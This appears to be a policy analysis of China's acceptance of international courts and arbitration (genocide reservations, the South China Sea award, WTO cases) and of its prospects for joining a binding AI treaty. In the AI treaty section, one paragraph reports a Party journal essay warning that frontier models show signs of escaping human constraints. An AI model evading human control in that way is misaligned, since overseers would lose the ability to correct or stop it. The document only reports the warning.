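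When the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda in 2002 over the war on Congolese territory, it argued that Rwanda's reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention was incompatible with the convention. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument on 3 February 2006. It held that the reservation affected only the court's jurisdiction, not Rwanda's duties regarding genocide, and that a reservation meant "to exclude a particular method of settling a dispute" was compatible with the convention. Congo also argued that the ban on genocide is a peremptory norm, from which no state may exempt itself. The court agreed, but held that a rule's importance does not give a court jurisdiction over breaches of it. It also upheld Rwanda's exclusion of Article 22 of the racial discrimination convention, which China excluded in 1981. The court voted fifteen to two, with a Chinese judge,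 Shi Jiuyong, presiding.

Five of the fifteen judges wrote separately to say that the result troubled them. Higgins and colleagues argued that the system the court set out in 1951 had not worked, because it relied on governments to object to one another's reservations and few did. By December 2005 there were 28 reservations to the Genocide Convention, and 18 states had objected. By then, 75 states had made reservations to the convention on discrimination against women, and only 18 had objected.

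Their main point was that the Genocide Convention has no committee to review the parties' conduct, so states must monitor one another, and Article IX lets a state act on what it finds. On this view, a reservation to Article IX removes much of the treaty's supervision. The five conceded that the convention would not collapse if some states opted out, and that its drafters could have made the court's jurisdiction compulsory for everyone. They concluded only that the reservation's compatibility with the convention was "not self-evident" and that the court should look at the matter again.

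The court still upholds such reservations, so China's is safe under current law. When Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates in March 2025 for supporting a militia accused of genocide, the Emirates relied on its own reservation to Article IX. The court found in May that it plainly lacked jurisdiction and struck the case from its list, though seven of the sixteen judges voted against striking it out at that stage.

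Higgins and colleagues added that, beyond the Genocide Convention too, a reservation is not valid just because it concerns procedure. A state that joined a human rights treaty but refused to submit reports to its committee might defeat the treaty's purpose, because the treaty operates through the committee's review of those reports. States may therefore have less legal freedom to opt out of a compliance body than out of a court, unless the treaty itself allows it, as the Convention against Torture does for inquiries.

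Objecting governments also have a stronger response than Britain's, though few use it. The Netherlands has declared that it will not apply certain rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to a state that excludes the dispute procedures attached to them. Those rules let a state escape a treaty it considers invalid. A state that refuses the procedures therefore cannot use the rules against the Netherlands, which hurts it more than a protest would. The method works only where the rules benefit the reserving state. It does not suit the Genocide Convention, because no one would want to penalize China for refusing Article IX by releasing it from the ban on genocide.

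### How unusual is China?

Jean Galbraith, an American law professor, compared how governments respond to the two common types of optional clause. Where a treaty lets parties opt out of the ICJ's jurisdiction, about 20 per cent do, which leaves about 80 per cent bound. Where they have to opt in, about 5 per cent do.

Such a large gap suggests that many governments have no firm view about the court and accept the treaty's default. China, by contrast, has opted out in all nine treaties in the table that expressly allow it, which puts it in the minority every time.

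That minority includes democracies as well as dictatorships. Brazil, Colombia and the Bahamas opted out of the dispute-settlement clause in the Terrorist Bombings Convention, as did Algeria, Bahrain and Cuba. India's reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention requires the consent of all parties each time a dispute is to go to the International Court of Justice. In practice this protects India as effectively as China's outright refusal protects China, although India's wording explicitly allows for consent in a particular case.

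The United States also nearly always opts out. It excluded the dispute clauses in the treaties on torture, terrorist bombings, organised crime and corruption, and its reservation to the Genocide Convention requires its specific consent to each case. Its main difference from China is that it had accepted the court in older agreements, including a 1955 treaty with Iran and a protocol to the convention on consular relations. It lost cases under both, withdrew from the protocol in 2005 and announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty with Iran. China never joined the protocol and has had few such commitments to withdraw from.

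Russia took the opposite approach for a time. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union withdrew its reservations to Article IX and to the court clauses in several other human rights treaties in 1989, and most of its allies did the same within a few years. Georgia used one of those clauses to sue Russia in 2008, and Ukraine used two of them, in 2017 and 2022. Russia's experience could give Chinese officials a reason to keep their own reservations.

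### China's reasons and the replies to them

Chinese governments have long said that states should settle their disputes by negotiation and consultation. Moynihan (2017), in *China's Evolving Approach to International Dispute Settlement*, finds that this preference is strongest where sovereignty is at stake, and that China is generally hostile to adjudication in those cases.

The government gave a fuller argument in December 2014, in a position paper on its dispute with the Philippines in the South China Sea. The paper, published by Beijing Review (2014), defends the law of the sea convention's exceptions to compulsory jurisdiction for territorial matters. It cites a standard commentary's view that, without these exceptions, some states might have been "dissuaded from ratifying the Convention or even signing it". The argument is as much about participation as sovereignty, since it implies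 that more states will join a treaty if they can keep their most sensitive disputes away from judges. This is reasonable, and the drafters of most modern opt-out clauses seem to have accepted it.

China's distrust also has a historical reason. The People's Republic had no part in the UN for its first 22 years, and no Chinese judge sat on the ICJ between 1967 and 1985. A government that had just recovered its UN seat had some reason to see the court as belonging to other countries.

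Barelli (2025), in *China and Discourse Power in International Law*, adds that every powerful state has reason to keep its distance from the ICJ, because the court can rule on very sensitive matters and some governments now bring cases as a political tactic. The Gambia's case against Myanmar shows that a state can sue without being a victim itself, so a country with as many critics as China could expect to be sued often.

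Critics can reply that these reasons justify much narrower exclusions than China's. Argentina, for example, reserved against Article IX of the Genocide Convention only for disputes connected with certain territories that it claims. Governments also tailor their declarations under the Optional Clause. Australia's declaration excludes disputes over maritime boundaries, and Bulgaria amended its own in 2015 to exclude the law of the sea altogether. China could protect its territorial claims in the same way and accept the court's jurisdiction over other disputes. Instead, it excludes the entire dispute settlement clause even from treaties on corruption and drug trafficking, where a typical dispute would be about extradition or evidence. Sovereignty over territory cannot explain that, but a broader idea of sovereignty that counts any outside judgment on Chinese officials as interference could.

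The historical argument has also weakened, because a Chinese judge has sat on the court continuously since 1985 and Shi was its president from 2003 to 2006. Negotiation tends to favour the stronger side. A small state that cannot persuade China has no court to turn to, and China knows this when the talks begin.

The criticism is also moral when the treaty concerns genocide. Higgins and colleagues wrote that a state which shields itself from the court "shows the world scant confidence that it would never, ever, commit genocide". They were judging a reservation by Rwanda, but the remark applies equally to China, India and the United States. This criticism is a little unfair, since a government may fear false accusations more than true ones, although it would have a chance to disprove false ones in court.

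Some scholars think the policy harms China. Barelli cites Song Jie and Sienho Yee, who want China to appear before international tribunals more often and with more skill, so that it can influence how judges develop the law. Chinese officials have accepted part of this argument. Ma Xinmin told the General Assembly in October 2023 that the ICJ's pronouncements shape "the long-term development of international law", and China has taken part in three recent advisory proceedings, at little risk because advisory opinions are not binding.

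Barelli sees this as a slow move from rejecting adjudication towards weighing its benefits and drawbacks, and Moynihan also describes an approach that varies from case to case. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with Ma's "without exception" unless China loses more by refusing the court under some treaties than under others. Under an opt-out clause, it loses almost nothing. It keeps its membership, its vote at meetings and the other parties' promises, and gives up only the chance to sue. Its refusals under such clauses therefore show what China prefers when it has little to lose. They are weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice to keep a court out of a treaty it badly wanted to join.

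## When has China accepted or faced binding decisions by outsiders?

China joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996 even though it could not fully opt out of the convention's courts and tribunals. This led to the only case outside the trade system in which another government has taken the People's Republic to an international tribunal. China refused to take part, lost, and has rejected the ruling for ten years. But it has also lost many trade disputes and mostly changed its rules afterwards. In 2025 it ratified another treaty that lets other states take it to arbitration.

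### A convention without a general opt-out

Article 309 of the convention, as i-law reproduces it, allows no reservations "unless expressly permitted by other Articles". A government that joins therefore accepts Part XV, the convention's system for settling disputes, under which one party can take another to a court or tribunal once talks have failed. Governments may choose in advance among the ICJ, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and two kinds of arbitration. Neither China nor the Philippines had chosen, so they were subject to the default, arbitration by a panel of five under the convention's Annex VII.

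Article 298 allows a party to exclude certain subjects at any time. These are disputes over sea boundaries and "historic bays or titles", military activities, some kinds of law enforcement at sea, and matters that the UN Security Council is dealing with. China excluded none of them when it ratified, but on 25 August 2006 it excluded them all in a one-sentence declaration, which WIPO's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* reproduces. Chile and France have excluded the same subjects.

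China could not legally exclude more than that. Other states could still bring cases against it about pollution, safety at sea, fishing rights in many situations, and how much sea a state may claim. A boundary dispute could still go to non-binding conciliation, unless it depended on who owned disputed land.

### How the Philippines framed its claims

China claims the islands of the South China Sea and rights over most of the sea's waters, which Chinese maps enclose in a "nine-dash line". In 2012, after a stand-off at Scarborough Shoal, China stopped Philippine fishermen from reaching the shoal. The Philippines began arbitration in January 2013.

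The convention does not cover ownership of land, so a tribunal could not decide who owned the islands. China's declaration also prevented it from drawing a maritime boundary. The Philippines asked for neither ruling and based its fifteen claims on questions that would have the same answer whoever owned the islands.

This was possible because the convention ties rights at sea to the physical character of the land. An island that can sustain human habitation or economic life of its own has an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles, in which its owner controls fishing and oil. A rock that cannot gets only a territorial sea of 12 miles, and a reef that is under water at high tide gets neither.

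The argument applied to Mischief Reef, where China had built an artificial island. The reef lies within 200 miles of the Philippine coast and was naturally under water at high tide. If no feature nearby was more than a rock, China could have no economic zone there, even if it owned every rock in the area. The two countries' zones would then not overlap, so there would be no boundary to draw, and the reef would be in the Philippine zone. China would have needed Philippine permission to build on it.

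The first two claims were about the nine-dash line, and the next five were about the status of particular reefs and shoals. The next six were about Chinese conduct, including interference with fishing, damage to coral and dangerous manoeuvres by Chinese ships. The second-to-last claim was that China had made the dispute worse while the case was pending, and the last was a request for an order on its future conduct.

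### A tribunal formed without China

Under Annex VII, each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides agree on the other three. The arbitral tribunal's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015) describes how it was formed without China's cooperation. The Philippines appointed Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German judge, but China did not appoint anyone within its thirty days. The Philippines then asked the president of the Hamburg tribunal to fill the empty places, as the annex allows, and he appointed arbitrators from Poland, France, the Netherlands and Sri Lanka. The Sri Lankan, who was to preside, withdrew in May 2013, and Thomas Mensah of Ghana replaced him on 21 June.

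Shunji Yanai, the president who made these appointments, was Japanese. Chinese officials later cited his nationality as a sign of bias, since Japan has its own island dispute with China. But China could have appointed one arbitrator and had a say over three more. Because it did not take part, Yanai appointed four of the five.

China sent back every letter from the tribunal, but its embassy in The Hague informally asked the registry about procedure. On 7 December 2014, eight days before China's written defence was due, the foreign ministry published a position paper arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The embassy asked the registry to pass the paper to the arbitrators, adding that this did not count as taking part. In April 2015 the tribunal decided to treat the paper as a formal objection, and it held a hearing on it that July. China did not attend but received the transcripts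 every day.

Moynihan reports that people in the Chinese government called this half-participation an "experiment", and that some Chinese lawyers had wanted to appear and argue the case. China's lack of courtroom experience was a reason not to, since the Philippines had hired leading Western lawyers. Barelli thinks China stayed away mainly to make the tribunal look illegitimate. Chinese governments also had a tradition of refusing to have disputes settled by outsiders. Moynihan notes that the Qing government refused to arbitrate over Macao's boundaries in 1909, that the Republic of China would not appear in a case with Belgium in 1926, and that Beijing rejected an Indian proposal in the 1960s to take their border dispute to a tribunal.

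When one party stays away, the arbitrators must still satisfy themselves that the other party's claims are sound in fact and law, so China's absence did not guarantee the Philippines a win. The arbitrators asked the Philippines further questions, appointed independent experts and obtained old surveys from British and French archives. They disagreed with the Philippines about two reefs, which they found to be above water at high tide, and declined to rule on one of its complaints.

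### The 2015 ruling on jurisdiction

The tribunal ruled unanimously on 29 October 2015 that it could hear at least part of the case. *The Tribunal Renders Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility; Will Hold Further Hearings* (2015), a summary by the tribunal's registry, the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, is the source for the table, except for the last objection, which comes from later Chinese statements.

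| China's objection | The tribunal's answer |
|---|---|
| The dispute is really about who owns the islands, which the convention does not cover | The two countries do disagree about ownership, but the tribunal could decide every claim without settling that |
| The claims are part of drawing a sea boundary, which China excluded in 2006 | Whether a state is entitled to a zone is a different question from where two overlapping zones meet |
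| Both countries had agreed to negotiate, notably in a 2002 declaration with the Southeast Asian states | The declaration was political and did not bind anyone legally |
| Starting a case without China's agreement abused the convention | Merely starting a case cannot be an abuse |
| A tribunal needs China's consent | China is a party to the convention, which contains these procedures and lets no state exempt itself from them generally |

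The tribunal accepted jurisdiction over seven claims. It postponed its decision on jurisdiction over seven others because it could not tell whether China's exclusions applied until it had examined the facts. It asked the Philippines to clarify the fifteenth.

### The 2016 award

The final award, also unanimous, came on 12 July 2016. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Renders Its Award* (2016), the arbitrators first examined the exclusions China had claimed in 2006.

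The arbitrators took "historic title" to mean sovereignty over bays and other waters close to shore. China claimed rights to the fish and oil inside the nine-dash line but not sovereignty over the water, so its exclusion of disputes over historic title did not apply.

The boundary exclusion required the most work from the tribunal. If even one of the Spratly Islands could generate an economic zone, that zone might overlap with the Philippine one, and the tribunal would have to drop several claims. The arbitrators decided that a feature qualified only if, in its natural condition, it could support a stable community, or an economy that did more than extract resources and did not depend on outside supplies. Garrisons living on shipped-in supplies did not count as evidence of this, and neither did the fishermen who had camped on the islands or the Japanese companies that dug guano there in the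 1920s and 1930s. The tribunal found that even Itu Aba, the largest of the islands, was legally a rock and could not generate an economic zone.

The exclusion for law enforcement covered only a state's own economic zone, and these events took place in the Philippine zone or in territorial waters. The military exclusion did help China, because the arbitrators held that it barred them from ruling on a confrontation between Chinese naval and coast guard ships and Philippine marines at Second Thomas Shoal. But they refused to treat the building of artificial islands as military, because China had repeatedly said that it was civilian. To invoke the exclusion, China would have had to contradict its own public assurances.

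The tribunal ruled against China on the merits of nearly all the claims. It found no legal basis for historic rights to resources within the nine-dash line beyond what the convention gives. It also found that China had violated the Philippines' rights by interfering with its fishing and oil exploration and by building on Mischief Reef. Chinese ships had created a serious risk of collision, the tribunal found, and China's island-building had severely damaged coral reefs and destroyed evidence of their natural state. At Scarborough Shoal, the tribunal upheld Filipinos' traditional fishing rights and added that Chinese fishermen had the same rights if the Philippines ever shut them out.

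China's best objection concerned boundaries. Deciding which islands generate which zones is normally the first step in drawing a sea boundary, and once the tribunal had found that the Spratlys generate no economic zones, there was little boundary left to draw. The Chinese Society of International Law published a long critique of both awards, *The South China Sea Arbitration Awards* (2018). The tribunal's distinction between entitlements and boundaries is still reasonable, because what an island is entitled to also matters where no neighbour has a competing zone. China had also agreed in 1996 to the convention's rule that a tribunal decides disputes about its own jurisdiction, so China can be bound by the result even if it thinks the arbitrators got jurisdiction wrong.

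The case is also relevant to the criticism that China could protect its territorial claims with narrower exclusions instead of refusing whole dispute clauses. China tried a narrower exclusion here, and five arbitrators decided how far it reached. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that only a complete refusal is safe, though China made most of its complete refusals before this case.

### Ten years of refusal

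China declared the first award "null and void" the day after the tribunal issued it, in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic* (2015), and has not softened its position since. On the tenth anniversary of the final award, fourteen governments, including the United States, Japan and the Philippines, called it "final, legally binding, and definitive" between China and the Philippines, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026). China replied the same day that the award was "a worthless piece of paper", according to China Military's *China issues statement on certain countries' playing up of 'South China Sea Arbitration Award'* (2026).

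The Chinese reply raises a fair question about whether the award's supporters have given up the zones they claim around their own small islands. Japan claims an economic zone around Okinotorishima, where only two tiny rocks stand above the sea at high tide.

China's own statements make clear that it does not accept the award. There was some early hope that it would quietly adjust, and Moynihan noticed in 2017 that recent Chinese documents had stopped mentioning the nine-dash line. But an official map published in August 2023 still had the line, now with ten dashes, and the 2026 statement repeats the claim to historic rights. U.S. Pacific Command's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026) accuses China of having spent the decade enforcing the claims that the tribunal rejected, though the US military is an interested party.

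The convention gives the winner of a case no means of enforcing the ruling. Other great powers have taken advantage of similar gaps. The United States refused to comply when the ICJ ruled for Nicaragua in 1986. Russia refused to take part when the Netherlands brought a case over a Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized, but it eventually released the ship and crew and paid compensation in 2019. China has not reached even a partial settlement of this kind with the Philippines.

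### The high seas treaty

Even after this experience, China joined another treaty that uses the same tribunals. The high seas treaty of 2023 protects marine life in waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. It borrows its dispute settlement rules from Part XV of the law of the sea convention and forbids reservations except where it expressly permits them. The Standing Committee approved the treaty on 28 October 2025, according to Caixin's *China Ratifies U.N. High Seas Treaty* (2025).

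The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2026) lists the declarations China made on ratifying. Like many European countries, China exempted itself from the rules on genetic material collected from sea creatures before the treaty took effect. It also declared that the treaty could "under no circumstances" affect its territorial sovereignty, said the parties should try hard to decide by consensus, and left out Hong Kong and Macao. It did not mention courts or arbitration.

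China had little need to restate its exclusions, because Article 60 of the treaty automatically carries over those a government has already made under Article 298 of the older convention. Trinidad and Tobago said this in its declaration, which the Dutch Treaty Database lists, and the UN Treaty Collection shows that Chile and France restated their exclusions. Türkiye never joined the older convention, so it had no exclusions to carry over and had to write them out in full. The treaty also gives tribunals no new jurisdiction over land sovereignty or over whether an area is within a state's jurisdiction.

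Another party could still take China to arbitration if, for example, China approved a project on the high seas without properly assessing the harm to marine life, and China could not stop the case by refusing to appear. China accepted this nine years after losing an arbitration case to the Philippines. The concession was modest, because the law of the sea convention already bound China to the same procedures on many environmental questions, and the disputes China cares about most are excluded. But it is good evidence that China will join a treaty with compulsory arbitration when it wants the treaty and cannot remove the clause.

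### Trade disputes

China's longest experience of losing cases is at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it joined in December 2001 after fifteen years of negotiation. No member can opt out of the WTO's dispute system. A government that thinks another is breaking the rules must first ask for talks. If talks do not settle the dispute within sixty days, it can demand a panel, usually of three trade experts. The panel's report becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, the WTO can authorise the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

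In its first years in the WTO, China tended to settle cases early and brought almost none of its own. Barelli writes that it went from a shy participant to a confident one in less than ten years, and that it learned mainly by doing. By the end of 2022 China had brought 23 cases, 17 of them against the United States, and other members had brought 49 against China. It has since challenged American, European and Canadian tariffs, among others.

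When China loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), it usually changes the measure the panel ruled against. It repealed a charge on imported car parts in 2009, amended its copyright law in 2010, and in January 2015 abolished its export quotas on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. Through 2024 no WTO member had obtained authority to retaliate against China, while China had obtained it twice against the United States, for about $4.2 billion of trade a year in total.

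Critics call some of this "paper compliance", meaning the law changes but the practice hardly does. A WTO panel found in 2012 that China discriminated against foreign payment card companies, but China's central bank did not license a Mastercard venture until 2023. In disputes over duties on American steel and chicken, later panels found that China had not fully complied with the first rulings. WTO rulings also don't award damages for past harm, so China paid nothing for the rare earth quotas it kept for almost three years after the United States complained.

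Even so, China has treated trade rulings very differently from the South China Sea ruling. One reason is that a government can change a tariff or a licensing rule much more easily than it can give up an island base. The other is that China exports more goods than any other country and has its own cases to win. If it ignored rulings, it would face retaliation and weaken a system that protects its exports.

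China has also supported binding WTO dispute settlement when it could have avoided it. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum in December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges, which stops the ruling from becoming binding. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. This interim arrangement is voluntary, and the United States has not joined.

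China has already lost a case under the arrangement. The European Union had complained that Chinese courts were forbidding companies to pursue patent lawsuits in other countries. A panel mostly sided with China, but in July 2025 the appeal arbitrators reversed it on the main points and gave China 90 days to comply. China had volunteered for a procedure that let three outsiders rule on the conduct of its courts, which suggests that it does not refuse outside judgment on principle.

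### Arbitration with foreign investors

China has signed well over a hundred investment treaties, mostly with single countries. Many let a foreign company take the host government to arbitration without first going through that country's courts. China's treaties of the 1980s and early 1990s allowed this only for disputes about how much compensation the state owed for an investment it had taken over. In 1998, starting with a treaty with Barbados, China began to accept arbitration of investment disputes in general. Around that time, its own companies started to invest heavily abroad and needed the same protection.

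The older clauses still limit the claims investors can bring. AsiaPhos, a Singaporean mining company, brought a case after losing its phosphate mines in Sichuan. In 2023 a majority of the arbitrators dismissed it because the 1985 treaty let them decide only the amount of compensation, not whether China owed any. Foreign investors have brought perhaps a dozen known cases against China, and none is known to have ended in an award of damages. China has therefore genuinely accepted investment arbitration, but it has not yet suffered a serious loss that would test its acceptance.

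Most of these treaties also provide for arbitration between the two governments if they disagree about what the treaty means. Ma Xinmin's "without exception" referred to multilateral conventions. China has long and repeatedly accepted arbitration clauses in bilateral treaties, though it refuses them in multilateral ones. The risk is smaller in a bilateral treaty because only one other government can bring a case and China helped to write the text.

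### Advisory proceedings

When the UN General Assembly asks the ICJ for an advisory opinion, any UN member may send in its views. China did so for the first time in 2009, on Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia, and argued in writing and in person against a right to secede. It later took part in the proceedings on the Chagos Islands, on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory and on climate change.

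China has used advisory proceedings at the International Court of Justice partly to defend the rule that a state can be sued only with its consent. In the Chagos case, which concerned islands that Britain kept when Mauritius became independent, China supported decolonisation but warned against using advisory opinions to get around a state's refusal to consent. China had an obvious interest in this, since the UN General Assembly could one day ask the Court for an opinion about China.

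Taking part does not guarantee influence either. In the climate proceedings, China argued that the UN climate treaties set the main obligations and that general rules on compensating for harm should not be added to them. In July 2025 the court held unanimously that the wider rules also apply. Its opinion was advisory and does not bind China, so China lost no legal right. Barelli attributes such appearances to a wish for "discourse power", a goal that the Communist Party formally adopted in 2011 and extended to international law in 2014. The idea is that a state that helps interpret the rules will find it easier to defend its conduct later.

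China has been similarly active at the Hamburg tribunal. In 2010 it submitted written views on the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining, an industry in which it is heavily involved. In 2013 it submitted views on a request from West African countries about illegal fishing, arguing that the full tribunal had no power to give advisory opinions.

### An organisation for mediation

The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), China's own contribution to dispute settlement, gives no outsider the power to decide a dispute. It is based in Hong Kong, where it says 33 countries signed its founding convention on 30 May 2025. The convention took effect on 29 August. By the time the organisation opened that October, 37 countries had signed and eight had ratified, according to Africanews' *International Organization for Mediation launches in Hong Kong* (2025). Xinhua Silk Road lists the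 eight as China, Nicaragua, Venezuela, the Republic of the Congo, Kiribati, Pakistan, Kenya and Dominica. IOMed's secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, said in an interview reported by The Standard (2026) that it had 46 signatories and 16 full members by July 2026.

A mediator helps the two sides reach a settlement but cannot impose one. Both must agree to begin, and either can normally withdraw. The mediator does not rule on whether anyone broke the law, and the talks are confidential, so a settlement creates no precedent for the next complainant. This fits what China has asked for since the 1950s, and it would have spared China the public defeat of 2016. But if mediation fails, a small country's dispute with China remains unresolved, just as it does when negotiations fail.

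*The Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed)*, published by Conflict of Laws, explains that the organisation can mediate between governments, and between governments and foreign companies. It has little record so far in disputes between governments. The first case it settled was a shipping dispute between a Chinese and a Singaporean company, and it held its first online training for disputes between states only in June 2026. China Daily (2026) reported that Qi Dahai, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's treaty department, has promised to keep paying for developing countries to use it. That should attract cases, though a country in dispute with China may hesitate to use a body that China helped to set up and helps pay for.

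### Do costs and benefits predict what China will accept?

Moynihan explains this mixed record by arguing that China decides case by case and accepts judges or arbitrators when it expects the benefits to outweigh the economic and political drawbacks. By this reasoning, China refuses them in territorial disputes because sovereignty adds to the drawbacks, but accepts them in trade and investment because the benefits are large.

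In this form the explanation is almost impossible to refute, because whether China accepts or refuses a tribunal, one can always say afterwards that the benefits or the costs were greater. To predict China's decisions, an observer has to be able to identify the costs and benefits beforehand. Two factors that might help are whether the subject touches sovereignty or Party rule, and whether China can join the treaty without accepting the tribunal.

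| Treaty or arrangement | Touches sovereignty or Party rule? | Available without the tribunal? | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea, 1996 | Partly | Only for listed subjects | Joined, later excluded all it could |
| WTO, 2001 | Little | No | Joined |
| High seas treaty, 2025 | Little | Only for listed subjects | Joined |
| Interim trade appeals, 2020 | Little | Yes, by staying out | Joined |
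| Investment treaties since 1998 | Little | Usually | Mostly accepted arbitration |
| Organised crime and corruption | Little | Yes | Refused the tribunal |
| Genocide and torture | Much | Yes | Refused the tribunal |
| International Criminal Court | Much | No | Stayed out |

Concern for sovereignty alone does not explain why China refused the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice under the crime and corruption conventions, which affect sovereignty no more than the WTO does. Whether China could opt out explains those refusals, and also why it accepted tribunals under the WTO and the law of the sea convention. But it does not explain the WTO's interim appeal arrangement or the newer investment treaties, where China accepted commitments it could have avoided.

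A third factor, whether China expects to bring cases itself, covers these. In trade and investment, China and its companies expect to bring cases as well as face them. Under a corruption convention, China would hardly ever want to sue another government, so accepting the court would bring it only risk. The combined rule would be that China accepts a tribunal if it expects to use it, or if it badly wants a treaty that it cannot get otherwise. That rule fits all eight rows of the table, but this is weak evidence because the rule was made to fit them. It is also easy to decide that China "badly wanted" a treaty after seeing that it accepted the tribunal.

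In 2017, Moynihan predicted that China would probably engage actively with dispute settlement in newer fields such as deep-sea mining. China's willingness to join the high seas treaty and its 2023 appearance before the Hamburg tribunal, in advisory proceedings on climate change, broadly support her forecast. But China has still not brought a case against another state at that tribunal or at the ICJ, so the forecast was less accurate about its willingness to litigate.

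It is harder to predict whether China will comply with a binding decision than whether it will agree to be bound. Its acceptance of arbitration under the law of the sea convention was as valid as its acceptance of WTO panels, yet it defied the arbitration ruling and mostly obeyed the WTO ones. The terms on which China joined explain this difference less well than what the rulings required and what the winner could do if China ignored them.

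## Would China sign and ratify a binding AI treaty?

China would probably sign and ratify an AI treaty that set up meetings, reporting and help for poorer countries. It might also sign a treaty that capped the training of powerful AI systems and let inspectors check compliance, provided the United States signed too. But China would be unlikely to ratify it before the United States did, and the United States may never ratify it.

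China has already approved one AI treaty. On 16 July 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it on 6 November. That was 113 days after the signing, about as fast as China has ratified any major treaty since 1980. But the approval is poor evidence of whether China would ratify a treaty with real limits, because China proposed WAICO, hosts it and gave up very little to join.

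### What China has endorsed

China's two main policy texts on AI support international rules without committing China to any. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI to stay under human control and supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern it. Nearly every item is something countries or developers "should" do. It also calls for a gradual approach, decisions by consensus and respect for differences in national policy. If negotiators worked by consensus, China could block any limit it disliked.

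The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is longer and more practical. It calls the UN the "main channel" and backs a new UN scientific panel on AI and a new UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Some of its safety proposals, such as sharing information about AI threats or recognising one another's safety assessments, could become treaty duties. But the plan does not cap computing power, prohibit any type of system or create a right of inspection, and it encourages "bold experimentation".

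China gives up little at present by supporting UN-led rules. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, points out that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. China's support would be tested only if the UN began to draft one.

The WAICO agreement shows what China asks for when it writes the text itself. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed it in Shanghai. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that no major Western democracy signed at the launch. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November and that China had been the first to ratify.

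The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement covers only civilian AI. Its aims include wider access to the technology, common technical standards and a joint response to AI risks, but none of the functions that Magliveras lists involves checking what members build. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, had published a proposal for a much stronger WAICO that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. China could have asked for WAICO to have these powers. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China was already running with individual developing countries.

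More surprisingly, China accepted that it could be outvoted in WAICO's Council, which tries to decide by consensus but, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Most of those votes will probably concern budgets and programmes, although Magliveras thinks the organisation could one day adopt binding principles. The Standing Committee approved the agreement in a single sentence that mentions no reservation, but governments seldom need reservations to treaties whose drafting they led.

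### Military AI and loss of control

China has supported only a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In 2018 it told a UN meeting in Geneva that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it did not extend this to developing them. Its definition covered lethal weapons that act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately and learn in unexpected ways. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing under this ban. China abstained when the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

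China's support for voluntary statements on military AI has also weakened. It endorsed the call to action from a summit in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, both China and the United States declined to endorse the declaration.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, the one limit on AI that the United States and China have agreed on. The understanding is not legally binding and has no verification, and neither government had said it wanted to give AI that decision. It sets a useful precedent for naming AI in a bilateral commitment, but it is weak evidence that either government would accept a limit on something it wanted to do.

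Talks went further in September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also created a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At most, these agreements oblige the two governments to talk.

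The strongest sign that China might want limits for its own sake is an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance, published in November 2026 by the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If China's leaders come to believe this, they would have a motive they never had for the test ban, because a cap would protect them from Chinese systems as well as American ones. But an essay in a Party journal is much weaker evidence of China's position than instructions to its negotiators would be.

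### The entry rules of AI treaties and drafts

Besides WAICO's agreement, governments have concluded one treaty specifically on AI, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Council of Europe is a 46-member human rights organisation, separate from the European Union. Its convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

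| Rule | WAICO agreement | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any state, if WAICO's Council approves | Members, the EU and states that helped to draft it; others by invitation |
| Entry into force | Three ratifications | Five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members |
| Withdrawal | At least one year's notice | About three months' notice |
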